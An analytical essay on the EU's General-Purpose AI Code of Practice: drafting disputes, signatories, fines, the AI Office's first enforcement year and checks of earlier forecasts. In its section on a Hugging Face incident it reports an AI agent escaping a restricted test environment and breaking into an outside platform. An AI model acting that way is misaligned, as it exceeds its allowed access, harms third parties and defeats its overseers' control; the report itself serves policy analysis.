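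It isn't clear whether the drafters restored part of the duty after the protest or had never removed all of it. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025), a news summary from 7 July, described the transparency measures as "limited", not deleted. The signatories had asked for public access to the Frameworks and Model Reports themselves, but the final measure provides only for summaries. The company is the first to judge whether even a summary is necessary, and the measure sets no deadline for publishing it. If Heron's developer decided that publication would not reduce risk, the public might see nothing, while the AI Office would have the full report.

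Torchio and Goodger listed the public transparency requirement among the things the final Code had "preserved", which is too favorable a description. ALLAI questioned how much high-level summaries would reveal, but welcomed the incentive for companies to treat safety as a public commitment.

### The lawmakers' letter

On 9 July, the day before publication, a cross-party group of five members of the European Parliament sent the Commission written questions. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, reported that they decried the "last-minute removal of key areas", such as public transparency, and the weakening of the provisions on risk assessment and mitigation. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, identified the members as Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky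 and Kim van Sparrentak. Voss posted the letter on LinkedIn and said the group still felt the Code narrowed the scope of the Act, as the negotiators had argued in March.

"Removal" overstated the change to public transparency, at least in the version published the next day. The charge of weakening has more support. The law firm Paul, Weiss found in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the drafters had "stripped back" the detail on what companies should put in their risk assessment frameworks and relied more on general principles. They also loosened the rule on risk tiers and reduced whistleblower protection to an example. But they had moved closer to the lawmakers' position on fundamental rights since March.

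The letter also asked how the Commission could believe it had safeguarded due process when it had not consulted Parliament on such significant changes, even though most providers had reportedly received the full text. This is weak as a legal complaint, because the Act makes the AI Office and a board of member state representatives responsible for the Code and gives Parliament no formal part in drafting it. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing by Parliament's research service, says that even the procedure for giving the Code general validity across the EU involves only the Commission and a committee of national experts. Members of Parliament follow the Code through a working group.

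But the complaint about unequal access doesn't depend on any formal right. If the Commission could show the final draft to the companies it was about to regulate, it could also have shown the people who had negotiated the law. Other participants also learned of important changes late. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reported in *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* that the final workshop on 2 and 3 July would present copyright provisions that had not come up in nine months of drafting.

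Benifei sounded much warmer after the Code was published. In a statement that Andrews quotes, he said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that model providers had "obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code". On 16 July he and McNamara, who co-chair the working group, called the text a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025) reports that they acknowledged the pressure from lobbying and geopolitics, urged every provider to sign in full, and warned against attempts to dilute the provisions.

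The lawmakers' earlier criticism can be reconciled with the July welcome. Before publication, they could still hope to change the text. Afterwards, companies were deciding whether to sign, and further criticism from Parliament might have given them a reason not to. Voss, Lagodinsky and Van Sparrentak did not put their names to the July welcome, but it was a statement by the group's two chairs, so the absence of other names is only weak evidence that they disagreed.

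### Industry's complaint and the case for the Code

CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, thought the drafters had conceded too little. In *AI Act* (2025), the group's senior policy manager, Boniface de Champris, said the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". He acknowledged that the safety measures were clearer than before, but singled out the rule on external evaluations, which WITNESS and ALLAI had found too weak, as too prescriptive. He also complained, fairly at the time, that the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on how the rules apply. The guidelines came out on 18 July, about two weeks before the duties took effect.

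De Champris's claim that signatories are at a disadvantage to non-signatories is less convincing. ALLAI expected non-signatories to need gap analyses, independent evaluations and extensive documentation to prove compliance. Verfassungsblog reported that the Commission had informally promised signatories a year of leniency if they did not fully comply at once. Marcelin and Apraxine note that some representatives of large technology companies, unlike CCIA, welcomed the changes as improvements.

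The critics split differently over copyright. CCIA said this chapter had got worse, citing new duties to handle complaints and specific requirements for search engines. Torchio and Goodger thought it too weak, because its main restrictions cover only data that companies crawl from the web, and developers also train on other data, such as users' posts on platforms. Communia (2025), which defends users' rights, had been most concerned about measures to stop models from producing infringing outputs. It feared that an early proposal would in effect force companies to filter their systems' outputs, at some risk to fundamental rights, and was glad when the drafters dropped it. Model providers had also criticised that proposal.

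The chairs and vice-chairs defended the safety chapter as the product of several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, shaped by difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints". ALLAI saw little of civil society's feedback in the result. It wrote that closed-door workshops with providers had dominated the final stages, and that the Framework and Model Report largely formalise what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did. Experts in the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had become much less open around the third draft, but the two judged that it had mostly managed the process skilfully, and called the Code an "acceptable compromise". They thanked experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for contributing to their analysis, so it isn't fully independent of the groups in the dispute.

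The most favourable outside assessment came from Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute. Its August 2025 article, *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics*, argued that the Code would be valuable well beyond Europe because it clarified the world's most comprehensive AI law and gave other governments a "playbook" for making such decisions democratically. The first reason holds whatever one thinks of the drafting, but the second is harder to accept because the article calls the process "transparent" and "inclusive" after describing complaints that US companies had privileged access to it.

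Chatham House wanted the AI Office to work with the drafters on a public report about the lessons of the process, including which meetings should be open and how regulators should deal with lobbying. Torchio and Goodger pointed out that no EU legislation governs how the Commission develops a code of practice. They wanted the Commission to adopt official guidelines that would ensure fairer representation and more transparency next time.

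## Who signed, and how the July 2025 judgements have held up to December 2026

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to assess the Code before companies could rely on it. Both confirmed that it was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, the Commission announced the first signatories. Kroet (2025) reports 26, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

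The list has become shorter since then. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI and, from Europe, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The others are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias. The Commission listed xAI separately because it had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission did not explain there why the number of signatories had fallen.

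The total probably doesn't matter much, because many of the 21 are small or specialised firms that are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk. Meta is the only large Western developer that has signed no part of the code. The big Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, have not signed either. The worry in the spring that DeepSeek could sign and still ignore bias has therefore not materialised, though the Act still binds DeepSeek if it places models on the EU market.

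### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign. He wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act, and he sided with the European companies that had asked for a pause. His complaint about uncertainty is odd, since refusing to sign leaves a company less certain about what the AI Office will accept. But signing would have given the AI Office a long list of specific promises to check, and Meta may have preferred to argue about the Act's much vaguer wording.

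xAI announced at the end of July that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety chapter. It considered other parts of the Act and the Code very harmful to innovation, and called the copyright provisions over-reach.

The European Commission promised that, for companies that sign, it would focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Papadatos overstated the legal effect of signing when he wrote in AI Frontiers that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the law. The Act gives this presumption to companies that follow harmonised standards, whereas a code of practice only helps a company show that it complies.

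A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means". Meta has to do this for all its duties, and xAI for the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53.

In his August talk, SaferAI's Campos cited xAI among the signatories as evidence that the Code had reached "most companies that matter". He also said he expected Meta to look for convenient readings of the law, and gave the example of a notice telling people who download a model not to deploy it in the EU. He thought the AI Office would probably reject that, and that a long back-and-forth would follow.

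Signing the Code seems to be a poor guide to how careful a company is. The Future of Life Institute counts it as one of 37 indicators when it grades companies' safety practices. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Meta, which had not signed, came fourth of nine companies with a D+. xAI and Mistral both failed, and Mistral, which had signed the whole Code, came last. The gap may have been widened by the institute's survey, which Meta answered and the other two did not.

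### Fines and the enforcement timetable

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as planned, though providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce risks and, in serious cases, request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

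A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore faces a maximum fine of €300 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up that earns €50 million a year, that maximum would be 30% of revenue.

Papadatos doubted that such fines would deter the leading developers, because many of them spend far more than they earn. If the company in the example spent €20 billion a year, the maximum fine would add 1.5% to its costs. His doubt seems justified for companies that rely on investors' money. It applies less to Meta, which is profitable and would pay a percentage of its entire turnover, including advertising revenue. For any company that wants European customers, losing permission to sell a model could cost much more than the fine.

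The campaign for delay succeeded only in part. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Omnibus did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Caroli and Uuk, who had argued in July 2025 that the rules for these models were ready, largely got what they wanted. The Commission still offers the July 2025 text of the Code for signature.

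### The AI Office's first year

During the first year, the AI Office received information from companies and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission describes these as its "first tool of choice" even now that it has formal powers. It says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and "are implementing" it. But it doesn't name them or say which commitments they meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the dialogues have changed anything.

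Shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, SaferAI and other organisations sent it an open letter urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, the signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, several members of the European Parliament and Yoshua Bengio, who had helped write the Code. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

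The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to make them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. SaferAI had singled out these areas in the Code, so the AI Office has at least started with important questions.

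Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but she said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Those developers were probably signatories, though this isn't public. If they were, their exclusion weakens CCIA's claim that signing puts a company at a disadvantage.

More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. They had either failed to publish the training-data summary or ignored informal requests. Only 21 companies are listed as signatories to the Copyright chapter, so at least ten of the recipients had not signed it. Companies must answer, and ignoring a repeated request is enough to risk a fine.

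The AI Office is still short of people for this work. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. The people who wrote the safety chapter had asked for 100 in the safety unit. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes outside help from a panel of 60 independent experts and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who advises the office on testing models.

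Axel Voss, one of the five lawmakers who had protested on the eve of publication, said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). He said this less than two months into the enforcement period, which is early to judge it, but he was reacting to a serious incident.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Uuk cites a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced in this case, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release.

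Papadatos had warned of this gap for unreleased models a year earlier. The incident makes it a practical problem, because a model can evidently harm someone outside the company before it reaches the market. It also strengthens The Future Society's complaint that companies don't have to prepare emergency plans.

The reporting rules seem to have worked better. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act.

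### Rights risks since the Code

A later case also tested the drafters' argument that other EU laws deal better with many risks to fundamental rights. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over Grok, xAI's chatbot, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform. The AI Office had no enforcement powers yet, so the Commission's use of that law doesn't show how the office interprets the safety chapter, which xAI had signed.

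The drafters can say that another law, the Digital Services Act, applied in this case, but it applied because the images were on X, a very large platform. CDT's objection about companies that only develop models therefore still stands. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface made the same point about ChatGPT, which the Commission has since designated as a very large search engine under the Act. As Uuk summarises her analysis, the Act can address how ChatGPT affects elections or minors, but doesn't regulate how developers build or train the underlying model.

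Legislators have closed part of the gap. Help Net Security reports that since 2 December 2026 the AI Omnibus has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people it shows. Rights groups had asked for developers to assess these risks in their models. The ban is stricter than what they asked for but covers a much narrower set of harms.

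The Commission's announcement of enforcement in August 2026 is also slightly encouraging for them. Its list of what providers of the most advanced models must address includes "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four specified risks. The chairs had wanted a narrower reading. However, an announcement doesn't bind the AI Office, and the wording may only reflect the Act's own definition.

### Published Frameworks and outside assessments

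Companies have published more about their safety policies since the Code appeared. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies as of December 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how the company's practices match the Code. Mistral wasn't among METR's twelve, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a full framework. Mistral may have sent one to the AI Office without publishing it, which the Code allows in some circumstances.

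Some of the gaps that Papadatos found in July 2025 have narrowed. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to its framework, and Meta with adding provisions on loss of control, which its earlier policy had left out. The Code may have contributed, but Meta never signed it, and California's SB-53 also gave companies a reason to act. That law goes further than the Code on publication. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models used internally, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter had suggested in July 2025 that such American laws might no longer be a priority.

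Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the quality of the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

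The safety chapter covers all these areas, but the scores don't measure compliance with it. Campos and Papadatos co-wrote the study, which used criteria from SaferAI's own method, and that method draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that combined the best practice of all its peers would score only 54%. The study assessed what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do.

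The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) directly compared companies' practices with emerging standards, including the Code, and found in December 2025 that they fell short. Companies still lacked independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for action. By the summer of 2026, the index found that their frameworks were fuller but had "weak teeth". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

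This last finding goes against Campos's hopes for the Code, because he had read the chapter as stopping companies from carrying on with temporary safeguards once a model crossed a threshold. Three signatories have since moved in the opposite direction. They may not have broken the Code, because it leaves companies the discretion that The Future Society and, to some extent, SaferAI had complained about.

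### Campos's two forecasts

Campos made two predictions in August 2025 that others can now roughly check. His "rough guess" was that companies would have to fulfil about 75% of the chapter's commitments by mid-2026. He doubted that the security measures against insiders would be ready by then.

Nobody has published a count of commitments met, so his forecast can't be scored properly. The Future of Life Institute's evidence runs to 3 June 2026, almost exactly the date he had in mind, but the institute grades companies on its own indicators. It found many basic elements missing, so he was probably too optimistic if he meant that each signatory would fully meet three quarters of the commitments, but he may have been about right if he meant that the leading companies would have some version of most commitments. His doubt about security looks sensible, since protection against theft was one of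 the first things the AI Office asked about.

He also forecast that the AI Office could fine Meta 3 or 4% of its global revenue within a year to eighteen months if Meta still hadn't signed and the AI Office gradually escalated. A 4% fine was never possible, because the Act caps these fines at 3%. A fine within a year was also very unlikely, since the AI Office gained the power to impose one only about two weeks before that year ended.

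The eighteen months run until February 2027. The formal steps reported so far are the requests for information, which Mätzler was still analysing on 2 December 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Whether Meta received one isn't public. Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must open proceedings, let the company respond to its preliminary findings and give it access to the file, under rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* that took effect only on 10 August. Until August 2027, the Commission also cannot fine Meta over any model released before August 2025. A fine by February would therefore be surprisingly fast, and Campos himself expected the AI Office to prefer not to impose one.
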